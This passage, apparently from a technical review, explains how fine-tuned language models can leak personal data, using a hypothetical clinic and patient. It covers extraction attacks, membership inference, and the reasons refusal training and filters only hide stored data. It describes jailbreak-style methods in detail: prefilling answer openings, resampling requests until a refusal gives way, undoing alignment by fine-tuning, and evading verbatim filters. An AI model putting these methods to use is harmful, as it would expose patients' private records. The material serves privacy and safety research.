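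The comparison can also mislead if the base model fails for an unrelated reason. Furukawa and Oprea repeated the medical tests with an instruction-tuned version of Qwen. Fine-tuning again increased reconstruction in nearly every setting. But when given only the name, the model before fine-tuning sometimes produced too few valid city names to fill the list, which lowered its score and made the gain for cities look larger than it was.

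### Larger models and a commercial service

Leakage grew with model size. Furukawa and Oprea fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights in the same way and gave the attacker a summary of each person's symptoms. After fine-tuning, the share of email addresses in the top five fell by 0.6 points for the 3-billion model, but rose by 4.8 points for the 7-billion model and 13.8 points for the 14-billion model. For dates of birth, the share in the top 50 rose by 1.5 points for the largest model, with small gains for the other two. The near-zero results for dates at 7 billion weights may therefore not hold for the much larger models that many organisations use.

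Leakage depends on more than model size. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B leaked email addresses at about the same rate as the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, while DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model showed only small gains. How often a detail was repeated had no consistent effect, although none appeared ten times or more.

The attack also worked against a commercial model whose weights Furukawa and Oprea could not see. They fine-tuned Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash on the medical data for five passes and attacked it with only the names. Google's interface returns probabilities for just the 20 most likely next tokens and cannot score a complete candidate after a different prompt, so they had to leave out the subtraction. The share of correct answers still rose clearly:

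| Detail | Cut-off | Base model | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | Top 5 | 0.7% | 2.6% |
| City | Top 50 | 2.9% | 8.1% |
| Email | Top 5 | 3.2% | 4.6% |
| Email | Top 50 | 5.5% | 13.2% |

The gains in the top 50 were 5.2 points for cities and 7.7 for email addresses, close to those for Qwen under the same conditions. So limiting how many token probabilities customers can see made the attack less convenient but did not stop it.

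The Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek results come from full fine-tuning, and Li and Wang also did not test adapters. A clinic that trains a small LoRA adapter may leak less, but neither study measured the difference.

### Memorised details or completed patterns

If Anna's address is anna.lindqvist@gmail.com, a model can produce it without ever having seen it. Luo and colleagues argue that this explains most of the leaks of personal data that earlier researchers had reported. They calculate the overlap between a prompt and a detail as follows:

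overlap = length of the longest string shared by the prompt and the detail ÷ length of the detail

If the prompt contains the fax number 555 0142 and the phone number is 555 0143, six of the seven digits match and the overlap is 0.86. For email addresses, Luo and colleagues calculate the overlap separately for the parts before and after the @ sign and take a weighted average.

Their largest model produced the right email address for 1.08% of prompts taken from its training data and the right phone number for 0.23%. When they counted only prompts with an overlap below 0.5, both rates fell almost to zero. Prompts that contained just a person's name, or the name and one other detail, recovered 0.06% of email addresses. Across the three models they tested, about 80% of the addresses recovered this way were at Gmail, usually with the person's name before the @ sign. The few phone numbers these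 prompts recovered were all Russian, and the email address in each prompt contained the digits.

In their most telling test, Luo and colleagues collected 16,826 examples of people whose addresses were not in the training data and compared success rates at each level of overlap. The rates were almost the same as for people in the training data, so training on the person's own data had made hardly any difference for most of the addresses.

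This objection is weaker against Furukawa and Oprea's results. The model cannot copy a city or a date of birth from a prompt that contains only a name. It can construct some email addresses from the name, but so can the base model, and the subtraction removes those successes.

However, a comparison with the base model does not account for patterns learned during fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model may learn which cities are common in the clinic's letters, or how the invented email addresses usually look, and would then guess better than the base model even for people who were never in the data. The test with unseen people would catch this, but Furukawa and Oprea compare their results only with the base model, so their gains may include some better guessing. The 14.7-point gain for cities is the most doubtful, because a prompt in the style of the training records might make the common cities in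 those records more probable. The email results are harder to explain this way, at least for addresses with random letters.

Luo and colleagues did not examine fine-tuned models, and even for web text the evidence is mixed. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) found that the smallest Pythia model tested, with 160 million weights, reproduced 2.7% of personal details exactly. The rate rose with model size and with more training, but larger models are also better at completing patterns, so the rise doesn't by itself show memorisation.

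Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) test this more directly in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*. They took English web texts that lead up to an email address, phone number or Twitter handle, translated them into four languages, and had several models continue them. The models still produced some of the details, although a search for a sample of the translations indicated that they had not been online. The success rate fell sharply when the researchers paraphrased the text, even in English. A paraphrase normally keeps the names that make an address easy to guess, so rewording should have mattered much less if guessing explained all the leaks. But paraphrasing can also remove helpful cues, such as the words just before a phone number, so this result is evidence against the pattern explanation but doesn't rule it out.

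### Recovering training examples without a name

An attacker can try to extract training data without first choosing a person to target. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the examples that developers use after a model's original training to teach it to follow instructions, solve problems and behave safely. They used OLMo 2 13B because its developers have published its training data, including 939,000 supervised fine-tuning examples from this later stage.

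Chat models use markers to show where each speaker's turn begins and ends, and developers usually introduce these markers only after pretraining. Barbero and colleagues gave a model little more than the marker that opens a user's turn and let it write the rest. They generated a million texts this way and searched for the training example most similar to each.

How much memorised text Barbero and colleagues found depended on how they measured similarity. The usual method counts how many characters must change to turn one text into the other, and treats a similarity above 0.9 as memorisation. In a sample of 100,000 generated texts, hardly any passed that threshold. The researchers then used an embedding model, which converts each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. With a threshold of 0.95, they estimate that character matching had missed at least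 nine out of ten extracted examples.

For example, one generated text contained the same multiple-choice maths question as a training example, with the same correct answer and nearly the same working, but different wrong options. The character score was 0.699 and the embedding score 0.986.

The tenfold figure depends on what counts as memorisation. Barbero and colleagues chose their threshold by looking at examples, and a model trained on thousands of similar exercises could write a new one that happens to resemble one of them. They did show that the generated texts were useful for training. They filtered the texts and trained OLMo 2 7B on about 930,000 of them. This model scored 78.5% on school maths problems, against 73.8% for a copy trained on the original examples, but only 50.3% on following instructions, against the copy's 66.2%.

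Character matching and embedding similarity can each be wrong about what has leaked from a patient letter. If the model paraphrased Anna's letter but kept her name and diagnosis, character matching might miss the leak. If it reproduced the letter with another patient's phone number, the embedding score would be high even though Anna's number had not leaked. A clinic would need to check separately for similar meaning and for exact names and numbers.

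Barbero and colleagues also unexpectedly extracted some training questions word for word from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained to solve problems by reinforcement learning. This method rewards correct answers and does not directly train the model to reproduce the questions, yet training had raised the probability of some questions from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. The researchers could not explain this.

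The method works only if the attacker controls the markers. Companies that host a model normally insert these themselves, so a visitor to the clinic's chat window could not use the method directly. A hosting contractor or partner hospital with a copy of the weights could use it without knowing any patient's name.

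## How an outsider can tell that a record was in the training data

Membership inference can reveal a diagnosis even if the record doesn't mention it. Suppose the clinic fine-tunes a second model only on its cancer patients' letters, including those about unrelated complaints. An insurer holds one of these letters, about Anna Lindqvist's sprained wrist. The letter doesn't mention cancer, but the insurer learns that Anna has cancer if it can show that the model was trained on the letter.

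*Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016), which began research on these tests, gave a similar example of a model that sets drug doses for a disease. A patient whose record helped train the model probably has that disease. Membership reveals little if the training set covers everyone who visited a hospital, but *Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models* (2026) warns that membership alone can disclose health information if the set covers a single condition.

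Removing names doesn't stop an outsider from testing whether a record was in the training data, because the rest of the text still affects the model. *De-identification is not enough* describes such an attack on a model that assigns diagnosis codes and was trained on 8,066 hospital notes without patients' names. The attack scored 0.79, where 0.5 is chance.

### Scoring a letter and comparing the score

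The insurer first uses the fine-tuned model to compute the average loss per token on Anna's letter. Models usually have a lower loss on texts they trained on. But the loss also depends on how predictable a text is, so a routine appointment reminder from outside the training set can have a lower loss than her letter. The insurer therefore computes the loss under a reference model too, ideally the base model, and looks at the difference. With invented numbers:

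| Text | Loss, base model | Loss, fine-tuned model | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's letter (in the training data) | 2.6 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Appointment reminder (not in it) | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The reminder's loss also fell, because fine-tuning taught the model the clinic's style, but the loss on Anna's letter fell further. Finally, the insurer applies a threshold, say 1.2, and flags every text whose loss fell by more than that as training data. The insurer can choose the threshold by measuring the drop for letters that were certainly not in the training data and finding a value that very few of them exceed. If those letters don't resemble the clinic's, the threshold will be unreliable.

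*LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of reference model and found that the base model generally worked best. The base model is also easy to obtain, since the description of a published adapter usually names it. Few outsiders have the data or computing power for the likelihood ratio attack, which involves training many reference models, some with the record and some without, and checking which group the target model resembles.

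An attacker can also compare the letter with similar texts. One method replaces some of the letter's words and measures how much the loss rises. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Lu, Chi and colleagues, 2025) describes another, which puts a related text in the prompt before the record. The related text helps the model predict an unfamiliar record but makes little difference to one it has already learned. On a model fine-tuned on medical conversations, this method scored 0.942, and the two best earlier methods in the paper scored 0.847 and 0.837.

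Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, use the base model as the reference but look only at tokens where the fine-tuned model's first choice is wrong. Training pushes hardest on poorly predicted tokens, so in a training text the correct token often becomes more probable even if it still doesn't come first. Their score is

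score = sum of increases in log probability ÷ sum of decreases

If the correct tokens' log probabilities change by +0.8, +0.5 and −0.1, the score is 13. Changes of +0.4, +0.1 and −0.5, which are more typical of an unseen text, give a score of 1.

All these methods need token probabilities, and most need the record's exact wording.

### What a positive result is worth

A test's true positive rate is the share of training records it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of other records it flags. Raising the threshold for flagging a record lowers both.

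Many papers instead report the AUC, the scale from 0.5 to 1 used above. It is the probability that a randomly chosen training record scores higher than a randomly chosen record from outside the training data. The AUC averages over all thresholds, so it can hide a serious risk to a few people. For example, a test that identifies 10% of training records with certainty and guesses at random on the rest has an AUC of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. A test that scores every training record slightly higher can have the same AUC, but at a false positive rate of 0.1% it would find only about 0.2% of the training records.

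A high AUC can mislead, because a test can have one and still miss most of the training texts when few false positives are allowed. On a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, Ilić and colleagues' test had a nearly perfect AUC of 0.984, but it identified only 14.0% of the training texts at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

Even a very low false positive rate doesn't mean that most flagged records are correct, because that also depends on how many candidates were in the training data. Take a test with a true positive rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, and apply it to 100,000 letters:

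| | 1% were in the training data | 50% were in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Training letters | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Training letters flagged | 100 | 5,000 |
| Other letters flagged | 99 | 50 |
| Share of flagged letters that are training letters | 50% | 99% |

In general, if a share q of the candidates were in the training data,

P(member | flagged) = q × TPR ÷ (q × TPR + (1 − q) × FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the two rates. An insurer that tests letters about everyone in a city would be wrong about half of the people it flagged. If it already thought that Anna was as likely as not to be in the cancer data, a positive result would make it 99% certain. A negative result would tell it little in either case, because the test misses 90% of training letters. With a false positive rate of 1% instead of 0.1%, only about 9% of the flagged letters in the first column would be training letters.

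### Weak results on pretraining data

Membership tests perform poorly on the huge collections of web text used to pretrain general models. *Excess Separability* (2026) recounts that Duan and colleagues tested several methods in 2024 on models with 160 million to 12 billion weights and found results barely above chance. The models had seen most texts about once among a vast number of others. Near-duplicates also make it harder to tell which texts were in the training set, since a news story outside it may differ by only a few words from one inside it.

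The attacks might also have been too weak. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues tested this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025) by training more than 4,000 models with up to a billion weights and running the likelihood ratio attack with 128 reference models per target. The AUC stayed below 0.7 when the target was trained for one pass over a dataset of the usual size for the model.

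Training on the same records repeatedly made the attack more successful. Hayes and colleagues trained one small model for one pass over a full dataset and another for two passes over half of it, so both processed the same amount of text. The attack's AUC was 0.620 on the model trained for one pass and 0.744 on the model trained for two. On a larger model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

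Of the 1,000 texts that the attack most confidently labelled as training data, 713 were in the training data, but even the easiest of these to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Noor and colleagues found a similarly weak connection between membership scores and extraction in fine-tuned models. A clinic therefore cannot infer from a successful membership test that the model will reproduce its letters word for word, or from a failed extraction that outsiders cannot tell the letters were in the training data.

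Testing a whole collection is much easier than testing a single document, because weak signals from many documents add up. *Excess Separability* credits Maini and colleagues with a method for doing this. A partner hospital might be able to tell that the clinic trained on its archive, but not whether any one letter was included.

### Benchmarks that differ in date or topic

Some studies have reported AUCs around 0.8 on pretraining data, but many compared training texts with texts from a different period. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) beat the best published attack on each of eight benchmarks without querying a model.

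In one benchmark, WikiMIA, the training texts come from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017, and the non-training texts come from pages about events after the start of 2023. Checking only the dates mentioned in each text identified 52.3% of the training texts at a false positive rate of 5%. A classifier based only on which words occurred in each text identified 94.7%, compared with 43.2% for the best published attack. Even texts written a month apart can differ measurably. Scientific papers from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a tag used in submissions to one conference.

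Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, built a fairer benchmark from the public training data of OLMo 2. They matched texts that were in the training data with comparison texts that were not, by wording and, where possible, by date and quality. They also removed comparison texts that overlapped heavily with the training data. A classifier given only the words then had an AUC of 0.50, which is chance. Two of the 18 membership tests tied for the best average AUC, 0.68. One of them was among the simplest, adjusting the model's loss for how far ordinary compression software can shrink the text. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the two groups, AUCs shifted by up to 0.42.

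The clinic could make the same mistake if it tested its model on last year's letters and used this year's for comparison. A new letterhead or a newly approved drug would distinguish the two groups even if the model had memorised nothing. To avoid this, the clinic should choose some patients at random before fine-tuning and keep all their letters out of the training data.

### Stronger results after fine-tuning

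A clinic's 20,000 letters are a tiny dataset by comparison, and the model may train on each one several times. Ilić and colleagues tested this situation with 10,000 news texts for training, 10,000 comparable texts for comparison and up to three passes. The table shows the share of training texts their method identified:

| Model | Training method | At 1% false positives | At 0.1% false positives |
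|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | All weights | 82.6% | 33.1% |
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | LoRA | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion weights | All weights | 98.6% | 96.1% |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion weights | LoRA | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | All weights | 99.0% | 98.1% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | LoRA | 17.6% | 4.3% |

Even if only 1% of the candidate texts were training texts, about 91% of those flagged with the fully fine-tuned Llama model would be training texts. LoRA reduced the risk considerably, but its protection varied with the data. On shorter news items, the same method identified 46.7% of the training texts at a false positive rate of 1% for a Llama 2 model with an adapter.

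Ran and colleagues also found that adapters leak whether a record was in their training data. They trained one on 8,000 medical exam questions, and their best membership test had an AUC of 0.775 after three passes over the data. With ten passes, the best AUCs in their experiments approached 1. They assumed the attacker has the adapter's weights, which is realistic if the adapter is published, but a visitor to the clinic's chat window wouldn't have them.

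Results after one training pass vary between studies. *JUMP* (2026), which studies diffusion language models, reports an AUC of 0.53 after one pass, 0.73 after two and 0.90 for versions trained for up to four. Ilić and colleagues measured 0.895 after one pass with GPT-2 XL, and *SOFT* (2025) also reports substantial leakage after one pass of full fine-tuning. Limiting training to one pass should help, but a clinic can't assume it is enough.

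*Order of Magnitude Speedups for LLM Membership Inference* (2024) found that every method it tested identified more training texts as the number of passes over the training data rose. Another 2024 attack, by Fu and colleagues, trains a reference model on texts generated by the target model. According to Ran and colleagues, its original tests used models trained for ten passes, enough to make almost any attack look effective. When Ilić and colleagues reran it on GPT-2 after three passes over Wikipedia text, it identified 17.5% of the training texts at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 66.3% for their own method.

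Some clinical models show weaker signs of leakage. In *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025) tested Llemr, a model fine-tuned to answer questions about hospital records. The AUC was 0.54, and the test found about 1.5% of the training examples at a false positive rate of 1%. Rewording the questions and answers hardly changed the result, so an attacker wouldn't have needed the exact text to get this weak signal. But these tests used only the fine-tuned model's loss. On the Llama 2 adapter in the table above, loss alone found 1.9% of training texts, compared with 17.6% for the method that used the base model. Llemr may therefore leak more than these tests detected.

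A larger training set lowers the risk for most patients more than for the most exposed ones. Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, found that the average risk in fine-tuned classifiers falls steadily as the number of examples per class grows. Protecting the most vulnerable records this way would take a very large dataset.

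### Patients hidden by the average

In June 2026, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, published in Nature, measured this risk patient by patient. They used seven medical datasets, including X-rays, heart recordings and emergency department records. For each dataset they trained 200 diagnostic models on random halves of the patients, then compared each model's confidence in the correct answer for a record, depending on whether it had trained on that record:

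AUC for one record = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) ÷ √(σ₁² + σ₀²))

Here μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the confidence, in log odds, among models that trained on the record, and μ₀ and σ₀ are the corresponding values for models that did not. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two standard deviations are equal, a gap between the means of 0.1 standard deviations gives an AUC of 0.53, and a gap of 2.33 gives 0.95. Each patient's score is the highest among their records, because identifying one record is enough.

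The attack's overall results were close to chance, but in every dataset it could identify the membership of a few patients almost perfectly. With larger models, it did so for more patients. On a set of skin images, the attack reached an AUC of 0.95 or more for no patients with the smallest model, but for one in ten with a much larger one. Some patients remained exposed even when the attacker knew only basic details, such as age, sex, main complaint and vital signs.

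Unusual records were often the most exposed. Among the riskiest 1% of emergency records, the share from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, was more than twice as high as in the whole dataset. Mammograms with findings suspicious of cancer were almost 13 times as common among the riskiest records as overall, although the models were trained only to assess breast density. An audit that reports only the average would miss the higher risk to these patients. Differential privacy limits how well an outsider can tell whether any given record was in the training data, including an unusual one.

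These were diagnostic classifiers, not language models, and an outsider would find the attack harder than the researchers did. In a more realistic test, Knolle and colleagues attacked two public X-ray models using a single existing model as the reference, and achieved AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. The training and comparison images came from different hospitals, so these scores may partly reflect differences between the hospitals' images.

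A follow-up, *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026), found that training on a patient's old records also changes a model's predictions for that patient's future records, even if their health has changed. The predictions may then depend on the patient's identity instead of signs of the disease, which could lead to a wrong diagnosis.

*Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) found a similar contrast in language models between a weak average signal and serious leaks from individual documents. Text sampled from Pythia models barely improved a membership classifier that otherwise saw only the documents' words. Maricato then prompted Pythia 6.9B with the text just before an email address or phone number in each of 500 documents from its original training data. In 32 attempts per document, the model produced the exact address or number for 83 documents (16.6%), excluding cases where it also did so after an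 unrelated text. The rate was 35.8% for code and similar files and 12.1% for prose. It rose with model size, from 5.6% for the smallest of the four models tested.

The comparison with unrelated text rules out addresses that the model produces whatever the prompt, but it can't rule out guesses based on clues in the prompt, which Luo and colleagues describe. Unrelated text lacks those clues, so a guess would still count as a leak. Some of the 83 cases may therefore be guesses.

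## What alignment prevents and why the stored data remains

Suppose the clinic discovers that its model can produce Anna Lindqvist's phone number. Before giving staff access, the clinic trains the model to refuse requests for patients' details, begins every conversation with an instruction to refuse them, and installs filters that check questions and answers. A receptionist who asks for Anna's number now gets a refusal, but the number may still be in the model's weights.

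| Layer | What it acts on | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal and preference training | The weights, by making some answers less probable after prompts like those in the training set | Much of what the weights store, and often the answers to unfamiliar prompts |
| System instructions | The text the model reads before the user's question | All the weights |
| Input filter | Which questions reach the model | All the weights, and the answers to questions that pass |
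| Output filter | Which answers reach the user | All the weights, and the probabilities behind the answers |

A system instruction, like any other text in the prompt, changes the model's output probabilities for one conversation. "Never disclose patient details" makes a refusal more probable because earlier training taught the model to follow such instructions. The clinic can write one in minutes, but without it the model has the same probabilities as before. Of these protections, only refusal and preference training changes the weights, so only it could remove Anna's number from them. It usually hides such a number without removing it, for reasons explained by the standard mathematics of preference training.

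### Reward minus divergence

In preference training, people compare pairs of answers, and developers use these comparisons to build a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. If only the score counted, the model would end up repeating a few top-scoring answers. The usual objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it as

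maximise: average r(x, y) − β × D(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is a prompt, y an answer, π the model in training and π_ref the starting model. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) ÷ π_ref(y | x)) over the new model's answers. It is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability. The number β sets how heavily the divergence counts.

This objective has an exact solution:

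π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) ÷ β) ÷ Z(x)

The new probability of an answer is its old probability times a factor that depends on the reward. Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best solution, substitute π* into the objective, which for a single prompt becomes

β log Z(x) − β × D(π ‖ π*)

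Training cannot change the first term, and the second is smallest when π equals π*. Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, which trains toward the same solution directly from the pairs of answers, without a separate reward model.

Now say that the fine-tuned model answers a certain question with Anna's number with a probability of 0.35. The reward model gives that answer −7 and every other answer 0, and β is 1. Since exp(−7) is about 0.0009, the calculation is

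- Anna's number: 0.35 × 0.0009 ≈ 0.0003
- all other answers: 0.65 × 1 = 0.65
- new probability of the number: 0.0003 ÷ 0.6503 ≈ 0.0005

The number now appears in about five of every 10,000 samples. A receptionist who asks once will almost certainly not see it, but a program that asks 10,000 times has a better than 99% chance of getting it. A penalty of 20 would reduce the probability to about one in a billion, but no finite penalty reduces it to zero. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, also consider a strict yes-or-no rule, which multiplies the probability of every forbidden answer by zero. A perfect filter that discarded each forbidden answer and sampled again would have the same effect.

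The solution also preserves the ranking among answers with the same penalty. If every answer that gives a phone number for Anna is penalised equally, whether the number is right or wrong, the probabilities of these answers all shrink by the same factor, and the right number remains as likely relative to the wrong ones as before. An attacker who can see token probabilities and ranks candidate numbers by them would therefore get the same ranking as before the training.

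### How real training differs from the formula

The formula describes the best possible result, which real training only approximates. The objective averages over the prompts in the training set, so it does not directly constrain what the model does with other prompts. If the clinic trains the model to refuse direct questions in English, the refusals may not carry over to a request in German or to a half-finished letter.

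Reinforcement learning, the usual way of training against a reward model, also fails to penalize stored data that the model is very unlikely to output. The model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the weights based on the scores. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that these answers are already reasonably likely under the current model, which keeps each update close to it. An insurance reference with a probability of 10⁻¹² will practically never appear among them, so training won't penalize it.

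*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that reinforcement learning preserves earlier abilities better than supervised fine-tuning, because it tends towards solutions close to the starting model. Developers want the model to keep its general knowledge, but the same tendency may also help to preserve memorised letters. The paper studied performance on earlier tasks, not memorised text.

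Many organisations fine-tune a chat model that its developer has already aligned. The alignment training happened before the model saw any of the clinic's letters, so it could not have penalised the model for revealing Anna's number specifically.

In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (2024), Pappu, Porter and colleagues tested whether memorised details survive reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned a Google model with 1.8 billion weights on synthetic Python programs, many of which contained file paths with invented people's names. After fine-tuning, the model reproduced these paths in 54.8% of completions. They then applied reinforcement learning with three strengths of divergence penalty. The rate was still 54.8% with the strongest penalty, but fell to 46.8% with the middle one and 12.6% with the weakest.

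A weak penalty therefore removed most of these paths from the model's answers. But in a related experiment with the same weak penalty, a model ended up printing only "#", the character that starts a Python comment, so this is a risky way to suppress personal data. The strength of the penalty made little difference to the other 319 memorised examples, of which between 43% and 47% stayed memorised at all three strengths.

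These figures measure what the model writes when it always picks the most probable token, so a path that no longer appears may still have a raised probability. The reward model had not trained on these programs, so the experiment shows what ordinary preference training does to stored details, not what training against disclosure could achieve. The review *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) lists as an open question whether anyone can predict which memorised examples will persist.

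Preference training can also make a model memorise new data. Pappu and colleagues trained two Gemma models directly on preference examples, using a relative of DPO, and the models memorised 18.2% and 19.5% of one set of examples. A different language model memorised 0.9% when only its reward model was trained on these examples. A clinic that writes refusal examples should therefore use invented patients.

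### What alignment does achieve

Ordinary questions rarely bring out memorised text, partly because they don't quote the training documents. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested three open models that had no refusal training. When the prompts were everyday sentences or sentences resembling the training data, at most 0.03% of outputs were at least 50 tokens long and copied entirely from training text. The rate was between 0.14% and 0.52% when the prompts were the openings of actual training documents.

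In three of the four combinations of model and training data, models given no prompt or just one common word copied about as much text as they did after the openings, or more. Most of that text was software licences, code and templates that occur many times in the training data.

The low figure may not apply to a clinic's own model. Everyday sentences have little in common with most of a web-scale training set, but the clinic's staff will type rough notes that look just like the instructions in the fine-tuning data. Their ordinary requests are therefore closer to the prompts that brought out more training text.

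Alignment reduces copying further. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, compared two OpenAI models, the chat model GPT-3.5 Turbo and a less conversational version that continues text. They searched the outputs for passages of at least 50 tokens that also occurred in nine terabytes of web text. Such passages made up about 0.85% of the tokens generated by the less conversational model and 0.02% of those generated by the chat model. Cooper also notes that standard extraction methods seldom recover training data from models aligned to behave as chatbots.

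The standard way to extract a training document from a model is to supply the first half and let the model continue. This fails on a chat model, which starts a new turn instead of continuing the user's text. The model may also refuse.

### Training data from aligned commercial models

Nasr and colleagues then found an unusual type of request that made the chat model write like a base model instead of conversationally. Much of the text was nonsense, but the model emitted training data at 150 times its normal rate. For about $200, they recovered more than 10,000 different memorised passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. They checked 15,000 outputs for personal data and found memorised details, such as email addresses and phone numbers, in 16.9%.

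They also used the recovered passages to test how well the usual method detects memorisation in an aligned model. They took the 1,000 longest passages and gave the chat model everything except the last 50 tokens. It completed only 3.5% of them exactly, although it had produced all 1,000 in response to the unusual request. The less conversational model completed 75%. These passages are far from typical, so 75% is not a general extraction rate. But the result shows that a standard test can miss most of what an aligned model can reproduce. If the clinic adds its own refusal training, it would learn more by testing the model before that step.

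Of the models the researchers tried, the request worked only on that one, and they told OpenAI about it 90 days before publishing. The text came from the model's original training on web data, so the experiment doesn't show how much a fine-tuned clinic model would leak. A later version of the work, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), added a second attack, which uses further training to undo the alignment. In *Retracing the Past*, Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025) found the 2023 method unreliable but still recovered training text from aligned models with public weights, after weakening their alignment.

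Commercial models still leaked well-known books. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four models the opening words of a book and asked them to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, reproducing 76.8% and 70.3% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first. The researchers then sent random variations of the request until one succeeded, which took 258 for Claude and 5,179 for GPT-4.1. Claude then reproduced 95.8% of the novel, while GPT-4.1 reproduced 4.0% and refused to continue after the first chapter.

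As in the example with Anna's number, refusals made each attempt unlikely to succeed, but the attack still worked when repeated many times. Limiting how often each person can query the service would slow this kind of attack.

The results varied widely, and most of the experiments with copyrighted books recovered 10% of the text or less. Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model, so their figures can't be used to rank the four companies' safeguards. A famous novel is also easy to extract because copies and quotations appear all over the web. Anna's letter may appear only once or a few times in the clinic's data, although the model trains on it much later than on the novel.

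### Why refusals depend on the first few words

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) say that many of these weaknesses may have a common cause. They tested Llama 2 and Gemma models on 330 harmful requests. The aligned Llama model began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases.

To test how much these openings matter, the researchers wrote the start of the answer and let the unaligned base models continue. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests without a supplied opening, but to only 2.1% when the answer started with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the Gemma base model, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. The base models had already learned from ordinary text that a refusal usually continues as a refusal, so alignment training only has to make the opening more likely.

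Qi and colleagues also compared the aligned and base models token by token on harmful answers. The models differed much more in the first few tokens than in later ones. When they started the aligned models' answers with the first few tokens of a harmful reply, the rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more tokens.

This is partly because training adjusts a model most strongly on tokens to which it assigns a low probability. Before alignment, "I cannot" is an improbable answer to a harmful request, so training on those words adjusts the model strongly. Once they are in place, the rest of the refusal is easy to predict, and training on it adjusts the model only weakly. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives a similar result mathematically, with the training signal concentrated on the tokens that begin the refusal. The training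 examples reinforce the effect, because their writers don't normally begin a refusal by complying with the request.

The reward formula supports the same conclusion. If every answer that begins "Anna's phone number is" receives the same penalty, whatever digits follow, training makes that opening improbable. But once the opening is there, the probabilities of the digits that follow are unchanged, because the penalty was the same for all of them.

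Someone who runs their own copy of the model can choose how its answers begin. Some commercial services have allowed this too, including Anthropic's in 2024. Qi and colleagues tested harmful requests but not requests for personal data. Refusals to disclose patient details may be equally shallow because the same training methods produce them, but this is an inference.

Developers can make refusals deeper. Qi and colleagues trained a model on examples of answers that start out harmful and then turn into refusals. This changed the probabilities further into the answer and made the model more resistant to several attacks. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the alignment of current models as shallow. It trains a model to assess the request before deciding how to respond. The effect of this training was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. Overwriting the decision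 changed the safety of the reply.

### Why filters miss paraphrases

An output filter can compare each answer with the training documents and block any that match. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built a strict version. Each time the model chooses a token, the filter checks whether the last ten tokens appear as a sequence in its index of the training data and, if so, makes the model choose a different token. To save space, the researchers indexed only sequences that appeared at least ten times in the data, but a clinic with 20,000 letters could easily index every sequence.

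The filter blocks every exact match in its index, and it made the models' outputs much less similar to the training text overall. But changing one token in ten is enough to get a passage past it. The models often did this without being prompted to, by misspelling a word, changing the capitalisation or replacing "and" with "&", and then continued with the memorised text. When Ippolito and colleagues counted near-copies as well as exact ones in unfiltered output, they found up to twice as many memorised passages.

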